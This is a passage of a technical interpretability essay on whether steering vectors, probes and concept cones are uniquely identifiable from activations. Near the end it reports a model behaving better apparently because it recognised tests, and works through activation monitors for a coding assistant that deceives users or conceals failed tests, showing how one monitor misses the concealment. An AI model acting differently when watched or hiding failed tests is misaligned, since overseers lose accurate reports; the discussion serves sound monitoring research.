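The null-space argument is much stronger when applied to one behaviour instead of all the output scores. If each of n inputs gives one number, such as s, then to first order at least d − n of the d dimensions have no effect on any of these numbers. With 100 prompts and the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, that is at least 3,996 dimensions. Here the null space is exact to first order, and it results from what the experimenter chose to measure, so recording more outcomes would shrink it.

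Longer texts involve many outcomes, and *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that directions ignored in a simple account matter there. For each input, the paper defines an axis from the current representation to one that expresses the target concept. Two steering vectors at the same angle to this axis can have different effects, because the part perpendicular to the axis can help or hinder the change. This is consistent with a single readout for each input, since the axis toward a concept may differ from the direction to which the output is most sensitive.

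### Whether independent directions indicate separate mechanisms

Wollschläger and colleagues have a reply to the single-readout argument. They observed that ablating one of two orthogonal refusal directions could weaken the other in later layers, so they introduced a stricter condition called representational independence. Two directions meet it if ablating either one doesn't change the cosine between the other direction and the activations at any layer examined. They found several such directions that each influenced refusal, and intervening on more of them at once had a larger effect. They conclude that several mechanisms produce refusal.

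The condition rules out the possibility that one direction works only by changing the other, but it does not rule out a shared readout. For example, if a neuron adds two inputs, changing either input does not change the other, but the neuron responds to both. Similarly, two directions that each have a positive cosine with g can be independent in this sense before the model combines them.

The larger combined effect does not settle the matter either. Under the assumptions used above for ablation, each of five evenly spaced generators removes 20 per cent of the activation's contribution to s, two remove 40 per cent and all five remove all of it. Separate mechanisms would also produce a growing effect. Distinguishing a shared mechanism from separate ones would require tracing which components each direction acts through. Cheng and colleagues did this for vectors from different steering methods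 and found that, at the same layer, they used functionally interchangeable circuits. This shows that different vectors can share a mechanism, but it does not directly test representationally independent directions, which the search selects for their lack of interaction.

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (October 2026) defines dimension differently, calling a behaviour t-dimensional if control improves as the steering subspace grows to t dimensions and then levels off. It finds that one dimension suffices for safety refusals and that several directions work about equally well, as expected from a single readout.

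This is compatible with a five-dimensional cone, because the study looks for the smallest number of directions that gives full control, while a cone search looks for the largest number that still work. With a single readout and enough steering strength, the smallest number is one and the largest is five or more.

Its other finding, that five dimensions are not enough for refusals in general contexts, is harder to interpret. The behaviour may depend on several readouts, but the failures differed between the two models tested. Ablation had little effect in one, and in the other it also made the text less coherent, so the method for constructing the subspaces may have missed the relevant directions or mixed them with others. Either way, the failure of five dimensions is not evidence for a cone of six or more.

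### Requirements that could narrow the choice

Penalising side effects can narrow many effective steering vectors to one. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) fixes how closely the steered activation must align with a target direction, then minimises changes to other features. In a simpler version, let the side effects of adding r be rᵀMr, where M is a positive definite matrix, and require g·r = 1. The only minimiser is M⁻¹g, rescaled so that g·r = 1. The retention term of Yu and colleagues has a similar purpose, but they accept any cone whose generators stay below a KL divergence of 0.1, which leaves a range of directions. A unique minimum gives a single direction instead of a cone, and that direction depends on which side effects M includes.

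Another option is to use only naturally occurring changes. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) studies answer correctness by swapping part of the activation between an input the model answers correctly and one it answers incorrectly. If swapping only the part in a k-dimensional subspace flips the predictions, k dimensions are enough to carry the effect. Swapping therefore bounds the dimension, which the study's other two causal tests, steering and erasing directions, cannot do. Swapping could show that one dimension of a five-dimensional truth cone is enough, although several different one-dimensional subspaces might pass the test.

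*Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) computes a graded subspace without a search. The formula is R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹, where R contains the correlations between activation dimensions, I is the identity matrix, and α here sets how much variation to keep. The same data and α always give the same result, but only because the formula defines it. The result is also not a cone, because it keeps both directions along every line.

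Pairs of inputs that differ in only a few concepts are more informative. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) models the difference between two activations as a sparse combination of concept changes. Each concept gets its own steering vector if the data identify these changes up to order and scale, but if they are identified only up to an invertible linear map, each learned vector can change every concept in the set. Correcting this requires, for every concept, pairs that differ only in that concept.

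An experiment needs several outcomes to identify several generators from behaviour. Yu and colleagues suggest that their generators might correspond to different kinds of facts, and they already have statements about cities, elements and animals. Measuring s separately for each kind would give three readouts. If all three point the same way, the data support only one direction. If they are linearly independent, the directions in their span that lower none of the three scores form a simplicial cone. The readouts determine this cone uniquely, and each of its generators raises one score and leaves the other two unchanged.

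For example, if two unit-length readouts lie at 0 and 60 degrees in a plane, the directions that lower neither score run from −30 to 90 degrees. The generator at −30 degrees affects only the first score, and the one at 90 degrees affects only the second. This cone is 120 degrees wide, so a search for orthonormal generators would miss it and could return any 90-degree cone inside it. The generators can also include components orthogonal to the readouts without changing any score, so a limit on length or side effects is still necessary.

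## Whether probes can single out a cone

A probe needs only labelled activations, so training many probes is easier than testing many steering directions. But if one probe can predict a label, many others can too, whatever the geometry of the concept. Finding five quite different probes that all detect whether a statement is true therefore does not show that truth has at least five dimensions.

### One successful probe implies a cone of them

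Let yᵢ be 1 if the activation xᵢ contains the concept and −1 if it doesn't. With the threshold at zero, a weight vector w classifies every example correctly if yᵢ(w·xᵢ) > 0 for each i. The solutions form a convex cone, and each still works after a small enough change in any direction, so the cone is open. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, if one probe classifies every example correctly, then there are 4,096 linearly independent probes that do, even for a concept with a single generator.

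A linear probe can separate activations perfectly even when the labels are meaningless. If there are no more activations than dimensions and they are linearly independent, the equations w·xᵢ = yᵢ have a solution for every choice of labels, including labels set by coin tosses. For larger data sets, Wendel's formula gives the probability that a probe can perfectly separate random labels, because a separating w exists exactly when the vectors yᵢxᵢ all lie strictly on one side of a hyperplane through the origin. In 4,096 dimensions, this probability is about 98 per cent for 8,000 examples, 50 per cent for 8,192 and 1 per cent for 8,400.

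The successful probes can even be orthogonal. With 100 examples, let w₀ be the combination of the activations that solves the equations. Together, w₀ and the 3,996 dimensions perpendicular to every activation span a space of 3,997 dimensions. This space contains 3,997 orthonormal vectors placed evenly around w₀, as in the construction for steering cones. Each vector's scores on the activations are proportional to those of w₀, so every vector and every nonnegative combination of them classifies the coin tosses perfectly.

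Testing probes on new examples reveals whether they have merely fit random labels, but it does not determine the cone's dimension. Suppose a concept has one generator, the remaining variation is Gaussian noise of equal size in every direction, and the class averages are ten standard deviations apart. If five orthonormal probes are placed evenly around the generator, the averages are 4.5 standard deviations apart along each probe, so each classifies 98.7 per cent of new examples correctly. This is the same argument as for a single readout, with noise in place of the model's resistance to steering. If the class averages are only 2.7 standard deviations apart, each of the five probes scores 73 per cent, against 91 per cent for the best probe, so weaker concepts allow fewer such cones.

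Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained probes for 148 kinds of object on activations from ResNet-50, using 50 images that contained the object and 50 that did not. All the probes classified their training images perfectly, but their average accuracy on new images was 81 per cent. For each object, the researchers then trained a second probe whose positive examples were images that lacked the object but that the first probe had classified as containing it. These second probes still detected the object with 74 per cent accuracy, and their average cosine similarity with the first probes was 0.62.

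The researchers attribute the overlap to spurious correlations. Some of it could come from how the images were selected, because images that score highly on the first probe carry information about its weights, and that probe was trained on real examples. Even so, a probe can reach nearly the usual accuracy without training on any images of its concept.

### What selects one probe

Suppose two concepts have generators (1, 0) and (1, 1), and each concept is either absent or present at strength one. Inputs with neither concept, only the first, only the second, or both have activations (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1), respectively. If the threshold can take any value, any weight vector pointing strictly between about −63 and 0 degrees separates the inputs with the first concept from the others.

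The training method determines which of these directions is found. A support vector machine maximises the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example, and here returns (1, −1), at −45 degrees. *Simplified derivations for high-dimensional convex learning problems* (2024) explains that maximising the margin is the same as finding the shortest w for which every example scores at least one on the correct side. *On Quantum Perceptron Learning via Quantum Search* (2025) notes that a perceptron stops at an arbitrary point in the cone.

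Logistic regression without regularisation has no best solution on separable data, because lengthening a separating weight vector w always improves the fit. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues point out that the direction of w then depends on the optimiser. Stochastic gradient descent tends towards the maximum-margin direction, but Adam, another common optimiser, can reach a quite different one. Penalising the squared length of w gives a unique solution, but it depends on the strength of the penalty and the scale of each coordinate.

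The difference between the class averages is (1, 0), the first generator. This direction is the better choice for adding the concept but is worse for detecting it. It lies on the excluded edge of the cone and does not separate the classes, because it gives both (1, 0) and (1, 1) a score of 1.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) measures this conflict along the directions (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ, where Δ is the difference between the class averages and Σ is the covariance within the classes. Increasing λ reduces the effect of the covariance, so when λ is large the direction is close to that of Δ. In the example, reducing λ turns the direction from (1, 0) towards (1, −1).

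The experiments tested three language models on true and false answers and on positive and negative reviews, with the steering strength set so that every direction disturbed unrelated text equally. The best probes had a 96 to 98 per cent chance of scoring a random positive example above a random negative one, compared with 60 to 89 per cent for the mean difference. Steering worked best in directions closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21 to 64 per cent of the mean difference's steering effect, but for sentiment the two were about equally effective.

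The two directions can also be nearly the same. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports average cosines of 0.98 and 0.99 between logistic-regression weights and mean differences for compassion in two models. For honesty in Qwen, the average was 0.80, an angle of about 37 degrees.

### Why a probe's weights are not a generator

With codes h₁ and h₂, every activation in the example is (h₁ + h₂, h₂). Its dot product with (1, −1) is h₁, so (1, −1) is the readout for the first concept. The generator for that concept is (1, 0), since adding it raises h₁ and leaves h₂ unchanged. For the second concept, the readout is (0, 1) and the generator is (1, 1). In general, if W is invertible, the generators are its columns and the readouts are the rows of W⁻¹.

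A readout turns an activation into a number, so it belongs to the dual space, the space of linear functions on activations. If we multiply the first coordinate of every activation by 1,000, the first coordinate of each generator is also multiplied by 1,000, but that of each readout must be divided by 1,000 to return the same codes. Sadeghi and Becker likewise use different maps to carry steering directions and probes from one model to another. For steering directions they use the map from the first model to the second, and for probes they use the transpose of the reverse map.

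Treating a readout as a generator changes the wrong codes:

| Intervention | First code afterwards | Second code afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Add the generator (1, 0) | h₁ + 1 | h₂ |
| Add the readout (1, −1) | h₁ + 2 | h₂ − 1 |
| Ablate along the generator | −h₂ | h₂ |
| Ablate along the readout | 0 | h₂ + h₁/2 |
| Read h₁, then subtract h₁ times the generator | 0 | h₂ |

Adding the readout suppresses the second concept and can make its code negative, which moves the activation outside the cone. Removing the first concept cleanly requires both vectors, so ordinary ablation with either one fails.

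We could not detect the mistake from reconstruction error. If we use the two readouts as the generators of a cone, we can reconstruct every activation exactly with the codes h₁ + h₂ and h₁ + 2h₂, which are both nonnegative. But an input with only the second concept would then appear to contain both concepts.

In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) call adding a probe's weights to an activation a "type mismatch". At the final layer, they first convert the weights into a direction by solving a linear system that contains the covariance of the output tokens' vectors under the model's current predictions. Repeating this in small steps changes the output probabilities as little as possible for a given change in the probe's score. Their proof assumes that the probe gives the correct probability of the concept for every possible activation, a requirement they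 call stringent.

Another conversion multiplies the weights by the covariance of the activations. In the example, if the four inputs are equally common, this turns (1, −1) into (0.25, 0), which points along the generator. This works because the two concepts are uncorrelated. Different conversions generally give different directions, because one readout cannot determine a generator. For any t, adding the vector (1 + t, t) raises the first code by one and changes the second by t.

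Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, compared mean differences with classifier weights in image networks, using concepts they could insert, such as a timestamp on a photograph of skin. They took the true direction to be the change in activation when the concept was added to an image. In VGG16, the mean difference was closer to this direction at every layer tested, while the classifier's weights separated the classes better. Their measure suits a generator because it describes what adding the concept does, but a probe that scores low on it can still be a good readout.

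### What labels add to identifiability

Labels provide information about H. If they gave the exact codes of every concept, and no concept's codes were a linear combination of the others', X = WH would have a unique solution for W. This would hold without pure inputs or the SSC, even with more generators than dimensions.

A yes-or-no label for one concept provides much less. The mean difference is the sum of all the generators, each multiplied by the difference in that concept's average code between the two classes. If the generators are linearly independent, it points along the labelled concept's generator only if every other concept has the same average in both classes. In the example, the first generator is at 0 degrees and its readout is at −45:

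| Combinations in the data | Mean difference | Separating weights |
|---|---|---|
| All four, equally often | 0° | −63° to 0° |
| All four, with the second concept in 80% of inputs that have the first and 20% of the rest | 21° | −63° to 0° |
| Neither, first alone or both, with the last two equally common | 18° | −63° to 90° |
| Neither or both | 27° | −63° to 117° |

Correlation changes the mean difference but not the cone of separating weights, because that cone depends only on which combinations occur. The cone widens when some combinations are missing. In the last row, the mean difference and the maximum-margin probe both point at 27 degrees, which is neither the generator nor the readout direction.

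Theorems on concept recovery rely on other assumptions instead of complete labels. In *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) gave early label-free results for image networks. They assume that there are as many concepts as dimensions and that an invertible matrix encodes them, which excludes superposition. Independent component analysis then recovers the concepts if they are statistically independent and at most one is Gaussian.

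Leemann and colleagues give two alternative conditions for recovering correlated concepts. Either each concept changes a different set of pixels, or the concepts' effects on the pixels are orthogonal and their relative sizes vary between images. In either case, the network must also ignore any change in an image that no concept could cause. The concepts are recovered only up to order and scale, and the scale can be negative, so each concept is identified with a line instead of a ray. With correlated concepts in synthetic images, one of the two new methods did best in 11 of 12 tests. Text has no pixels to vary smoothly, so it is unclear how these conditions would apply to a language model.

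*Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) defines a concept by one or more readouts. Inputs that share a given value of the concept lie in an affine subspace, a flat surface that need not pass through the origin. The paper's theorem uses one unfiltered data set and several others, called environments, each filtered by noisy measurements of some of the concepts. For any two concepts, some environment must filter on the first but not the second, and the filter values must vary enough. If the readouts are linearly independent, n + 2 data sets are typically enough to identify n one-dimensional concepts, however many dimensions the representation has.

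The theorem recovers the value of each concept for every input, up to order, scale and a constant shift, even if the observed data depend on the representation in an unknown nonlinear way, but it does not recover the generators. Rajendran and colleagues argue separately that the average difference between true and false answers is parallel to the readout for truth, because variation perpendicular to the readout averages out. That variation does not average out in the example above, where every pair that differs only in the first concept differs by (1, 0), while the readout is (1, −1). A concept's average difference is parallel to its readout only if its generator is orthogonal to all the others.

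*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) drops linearity and relies on contrasts between classes. Comparing sharks with turtles can separate the concepts found only in sharks, such as "predator" and "sleek body", from the rest, but not from each other. To isolate "sleek body", the data must include a class that has it and a group of classes that lack it but together have every other class-dependent concept. If this holds for every class-dependent concept, the theorem recovers them all up to order and an arbitrary invertible function of each. Such a function can reverse a concept's sign or move its zero, so the result identifies neither a ray nor an apex. The proof also assumes that the concepts are independent within each class and that the fitted model has no more links between classes and concepts than the true model.

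### Paired inputs

Pairs of inputs give more direct information about generators. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that subtracting one member of a pair from the other cancels whatever they share. The average of these differences equals the difference between the class averages, so pairing helps only by balancing the classes during data collection.

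*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* allows several unlabelled concepts to change in each pair. The concepts that ever change must have linearly independent generators, and their changes must vary continuously in size. For each concept, every other concept must change in at least one pair where the first stays fixed. This can hold even if every pair changes all but one of the concepts. Mixing the generators would then make pairs appear to involve more changes on average, so limiting the average number of changes identifies the generators up to order and scale. The scale can again be negative, but one pair known to add a concept would fix the sign for that concept.

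On a synthetic data set with correlated concepts, the method's codes had an average correlation of 0.90 with the true concepts, compared with 0.77 for linear probes and at most 0.58 for ordinary SAEs. But on data about refusal, the method scored 0.62 and the probes, which had the labels, scored 0.90. These scores measure readouts, so they give only indirect evidence about the generators. The theorem also requires the true average number of changes, which the researcher would not normally know.

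### What ordinary probing data sets vary

Most probing data sets have one yes-or-no label and therefore two classes. Under the condition of Zheng and colleagues, two classes can isolate at most two concepts, one unique to each class. Rajendran and colleagues need at least three data sets to identify one concept. The two classes and an unfiltered data set meet that minimum, but only if both classes come from the same pool and the filter depends on that concept alone. False statements written specially for a data set may not meet this condition, because they can differ from true ones in length, style or plausibility as well as truth.

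Pairs of true and false statements have another limitation. If no pair holds truth fixed, the pairs don't meet the condition for sparse shift autoencoders unless truth is the only thing that ever changes.

Unwanted features cause different problems depending on whether they vary with the label. If every prompt is in English, the direction for English cancels from the mean difference, but the data do not determine how a probe will respond to French. A feature that varies with the label enters both the mean difference and the probe. For example, Sadeghi and Becker labelled questions by whether a model gave a correct answer in any of six attempts. The model declined to answer 68 to 92 per cent of the questions it never got right, so the mean difference mostly separated declined questions from correctly answered ones and did not isolate missing knowledge.

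Labelling several concepts at once would be more informative. Suppose five concepts each add a fixed vector when present. Six suitable combinations, such as none of the concepts and each one alone, determine all five generators and the apex. The other 26 combinations can then test whether the vectors add. An unlabelled feature that always accompanies one of the concepts would still become part of that concept's generator, and this test would not detect it.

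## What can be claimed when the cone is not unique

When several cones fit the same activations, a claim is safe if it is true for all of them. Many useful claims meet this condition.

### Six claims and what each requires

The table lists the claims roughly in order of how much they require, starting with the least. The order is only rough because the later claims also require evidence that activations alone cannot provide.

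| Claim | What must be identifiable |
|---|---|
| An intervention works | Nothing about the cone, only its effect on the inputs tested |
| A concept can be read | Nothing about the cone, only a probe's accuracy on new inputs |
| A concept spans several dimensions | The subspace that holds the concept's generators, but not the generators themselves |
| A generator means a given thing | That generator and its sign; to interpret its codes, also the span of the other generators |
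| Two generators are separate mechanisms | Both generators, and the computations that use them |
| A monitor covers every form of a concept | The generators and codes for every form, including forms that the data may lack |

The first two claims require only that something exists. One direction that changes the behaviour is enough for the first, and one probe that works on new inputs is enough for the second, no matter how many others would also work.

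The third claim is about a subspace. Finding five directions that work is not enough to establish it, because a single readout can produce all five. The claim can still hold if individual generators vary between solutions, as long as they stay in the same subspace.

The fourth claim has a complication. Suppose the generators are linearly independent and one of them is the same in every solution. Adding that generator to an activation is then a well-defined intervention, but the generator's code may still be ambiguous. That code is zero exactly on the subspace spanned by the other generators, so if they differ between solutions, the code can differ too.

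Even a unique cone is not enough to support the fifth claim. The cone identifies which directions make up the activations, but a mechanism also includes how later layers use them. The data cannot support the sixth claim, because X contains no information about forms of the concept that never occurred.

### What all the fitting cones share

If the number of generators equals the rank of the data, every exact solution spans the same subspace. Ablating that whole subspace is therefore the same operation whichever cone is right, but what it means to ablate a single concept, such as "the second concept", depends on the cone.

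Every fitting cone contains the conic hull of the activations. If the hull is pointed and generators can have any sign, the cones have nothing else in common. For any other direction in the span, some hyperplane separates it from the activations, and a wide enough cone on the activations' side fits the data without containing that direction. The cones therefore share only mixtures of observed activations. The data also rule out very little, because the only directions in the span that no fitting cone can contain are the negatives of those in the hull.

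Nonnegative generators limit how wide the cones can be, so the part they share can be larger than the hull. If the factorization is unique, the shared part is the whole cone. If it is not, some generators may still be individually unique, and the certificates of Gillis and Rajkó can identify them.

### Reporting a range of cones

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the first of the two nonnegative generators can lie anywhere from 0 to 20 degrees and the second anywhere from 70 to 90. We can report the smallest and largest share of the second concept that any of the resulting cones assigns to an activation, rather than choosing one cone. With generators of unit length, this share is the second code divided by the sum of both codes.

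| Activation | Smallest share of the second concept | Largest share |
|---|---|---|
| 20° | 0% | 31% |
| 30° | 17% | 44% |
| 45° | 37% | 63% |
| 60° | 56% | 83% |
| 70° | 69% | 100% |

We can say that the activation at 30 degrees contains more of the first concept than the second, because this is true in every fitting cone. We cannot say which concept is stronger at 45 degrees. We can also rank the inputs by their share of the second concept, because that share rises with the angle in every fitting cone. With three or more concepts, the ranking can differ between cones. In the earlier example with a = 0.8, a second cone gave each input a code of zero for its strongest concept.

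The range depends on the assumptions, so a report has to state them. If the generators can have negative entries, the largest possible share at 20 degrees rises from 31 to 57 per cent, and even the input that looked purest might contain mostly the second concept. New data can narrow the range. For example, an activation at 12 degrees would raise the smallest possible share at 45 degrees from 37 to 44 per cent.

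Chemists who separate the spectra of mixtures have long reported such ranges, which they call the "area of feasible solutions". For a large model, finding the true extremes is a hard optimisation problem. Researchers can instead fit the model many times and report the spread among solutions whose error stays below a stated limit, but the true range may be wider.

### Whether uniqueness matters

Squires and Ravikumar consider uniqueness essential for editing concepts. An edit converts the activation to codes, changes the codes and converts them back, and two solutions can do these conversions differently. Suppose the activation has length 1 and lies at 45 degrees, and the edit sets the second concept's code to zero. The cone with edges at 20 and 70 degrees gives the activation (0.52, 0.19), and the cone with edges at 0 and 90 degrees gives (0.71, 0). The results of the same edit differ by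 27 per cent of the original activation's length.

They also give an example where the concepts produce activations only with some probability. Suppose an activation takes the values u and v equally often. In one model, concept a occurs three quarters of the time and produces u in two thirds of those cases and v in the rest, while concept b always produces v. In the other, one concept always produces u, another always produces v, and they are equally common. Both models fit the data perfectly. But when the activation is v, the two concepts are equally likely under the first model, while under the second only one of them could have produced it.

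Venkatesh and Kurapath claim more broadly that behaviour alone cannot show what a vector represents. Their experiments are weak evidence for this, as explained earlier, but their null-space argument is strong when the only evidence is a single behaviour.

Song and colleagues treat consistency across runs as a target that better training can reach, mostly for practical reasons. If every run produced the same generators, researchers could reuse labels instead of interpreting each new SAE from scratch, and could replicate each other's circuits built from those generators. People who share an SAE trained on private data could also offer better evidence that its features are not accidents of one run. Song and colleagues report that generators that match closely across runs also tend to have similar descriptions.

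Their theoretical case is less convincing for large models. It rests on a theorem that a suitable set of k·C(d, k)² sparse codes guarantees uniqueness for dictionaries meeting the spark condition, where d is here the number of generators and k the number active. Their small synthetic test had 16 generators with three active, which gives 940,800 codes. They recovered the generators almost perfectly from 50,000 random codes, so far fewer can be enough in practice. For an SAE with 16,384 generators and 64 active, the formula gives about 10^363 codes, so the theorem cannot explain the consistency they measured on language models.

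These two positions share the goal of unique solutions. Squires and Ravikumar want methods whose assumptions guarantee them, and Song and colleagues want researchers to measure consistency and train for it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) instead fixes the list of concepts before training the language model and forces its output through them. This narrows the set of equally good models, but it doesn't help with a model already trained in the usual way.

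Others judge tools by what they can do. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe how Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress empirically. In one of their examples, an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour in tests had dropped to 0 per cent, apparently because it recognised the tests. Subtracting a steering vector for this awareness raised the rate to about 8 per cent.

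The claim that the vector changed the model's behaviour is of the first kind and does not need a unique cone. We can read 8 per cent as the rate the model would show if it did not suspect a test only if we also assume that the vector reduced its suspicion without directly making it behave worse, which is a claim about what the vector means. We could test this assumption, also without a unique cone, by comparing the vector with others that disturb the model equally.

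Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that the team used to focus on fully understanding models by decomposing them into interpretable components. It now prioritises work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and work that describes model cognition at different levels of abstraction. The reasons include the need to investigate unwanted behaviour and the concern that models' written reasoning will reveal less of their thinking. These reasons do not imply that uniqueness is unimportant. Lindsey says that investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and a conclusion about what it was thinking is a claim about meaning.

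*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) shows one way to support such claims without a dictionary. One language model turns an activation into text, and another rebuilds the activation from the text. The training doesn't explicitly reward faithful explanations, and more than one text might rebuild the same activation. The researchers therefore checked their case studies with independent methods. They also tested whether the tool helped an automated auditor find the problem in a deliberately misaligned model, and it did better than the baselines.

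Researchers can also avoid choosing a dictionary by studying the network's own neurons. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that most of them are interpretable and that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods. As detectors of harmful text, the neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labels. Since the neurons are fixed, no matrix Q could mix them. But researchers still have to decide which neurons explain a behaviour, and that choice may not be unique either.

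### How many explanations fit one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations are unique, using networks small enough that they could list every candidate. Their first example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every part of the network by itself and found 85 parts, or circuits, that always gave the right answer. They then counted the ways to assign each neuron a logic gate consistent with its activations, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

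They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for computing XOR and searching the network for places that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. A place passed if swapping its values between inputs always produced the output the algorithm would give after the same swap. They found 159 ways to map an algorithm's intermediate values to places that passed, including some for each algorithm, so the network appeared to implement both.

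As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates.

Méloux and colleagues counted two explanations as conflicting only if they had the same goal and the same kind of simplification. This restriction matters because a mechanism can have several correct descriptions at different levels of detail. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this alone prevents interpretations from being unique, and that every circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself.

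They accept that several explanations may serve equally well for prediction or control, provided that researchers state the purpose. When uniqueness matters, they suggest stricter standards, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out. In their experiments, choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate.

Papers from 2026 suggest that the problem also exists in language models, but they differ on how serious it is. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can be equally faithful to the same task. A network has so many sets of connections that some quite different sets must add up to almost the same output vector, and the small differences don't change the model's answer if its margin is large enough.

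Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections, but connections found with one group of words also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. The same tests can detect a difference, since they did so in small models trained to use two separate rules. Each Pythia model may therefore use a single computation for the task, even though the circuit found for it is not unique.

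When *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied defensible choices in the analysis, it found the opposite, that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Different circuits can therefore be views of the same mechanism or different accounts, and we can't determine which by comparing their connections. We have to test each circuit on the inputs used to find the others.

Yavuz (2026) examined groups of neurons in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* like those in Cammarata's essay, where removing 18 "Lion King" neurons changed a model's answer to a riddle from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz selected 12 neurons for each question in three small models and tested all 4,096 subsets. Copying in the neurons' activations from a simpler question, such as who the main character is, made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, two subsets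 with no neurons in common each had this effect on their own. Yavuz based this count on the models' scores for the two answers and did not check the separate subsets by generating text.

In another test, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the correct capital city by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had no effect. The result also held on new questions. But replacing the neurons' activations with those from other questions changed almost nothing, so Yavuz found no evidence that they carried information about the particular question. The results support the claim that these neurons affect the model's preference, but not that they represent the answer.

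### Two monitors that fit equally well

Suppose a developer wants an alarm for deception by a coding assistant and has 1,000 transcripts, of which 100 are deceptive. The assistant misleads the user in some general way in 60 of these and conceals a failed test in the other 40. For simplicity, the activations have two dimensions.

Cone A has the generators (1, 0) for deception and (0, 1) for a failed test. Cone B has the generators (1, 0) for deception and (0.5, 1) for a concealed failure. Both cones reconstruct every activation exactly with nonnegative codes.

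| Transcripts | Number | Activation | Deception code, cone A | Deception code, cone B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 900 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| General deception | 60 | (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Concealed failure | 40 | (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |

With an alarm threshold of 0.3 on the deception code, the monitor built on cone A flags all 100 deceptive transcripts and the one built on cone B flags 60. Lowering the threshold does not help, because cone B gives a concealed failure the same deception code as an honest transcript. The deception generator is identical in both cones, so checking it would not reveal the problem.

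An SAE would probably learn cone B because it represents a concealed failure more sparsely. With unit-length generators, the codes for that failure sum to 1.12 in cone B and 1.5 in cone A, and cone B needs one active generator instead of two. Both monitors would score 100 per cent if the developer tested the alarm only on general deception, so judging a tool by its use works only if the test includes the cases that matter.

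The developer can find those cases by running both monitors and reading the 40 transcripts on which they disagree. Alternatively, the developer can report a range for the deception code and sound the alarm when the top of the range exceeds 0.3. For a concealed failure, the range across these two cones and those between them is 0 to 0.5. This rule catches all 100 but could cause more false alarms on other data.

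New data could also settle the choice of cone. In the original 1,000 transcripts, failed tests appear only when the assistant conceals them. If the developer adds transcripts in which it reports a failure honestly, and their activations are (0, 1), cone B no longer fits because it would need a negative deception code, −0.5. These transcripts would also improve a probe. A probe that adds the two coordinates separates the original transcripts perfectly, but it would give an honest report a score of 1.0, higher than the 0.8 for general deception.

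Neither monitor is guaranteed to catch every form of deception. A form that occurs in one transcript in 1,000 has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from a random sample of 1,000. If that form has its own direction, at right angles to the other two, both cones give it a deception code of zero.
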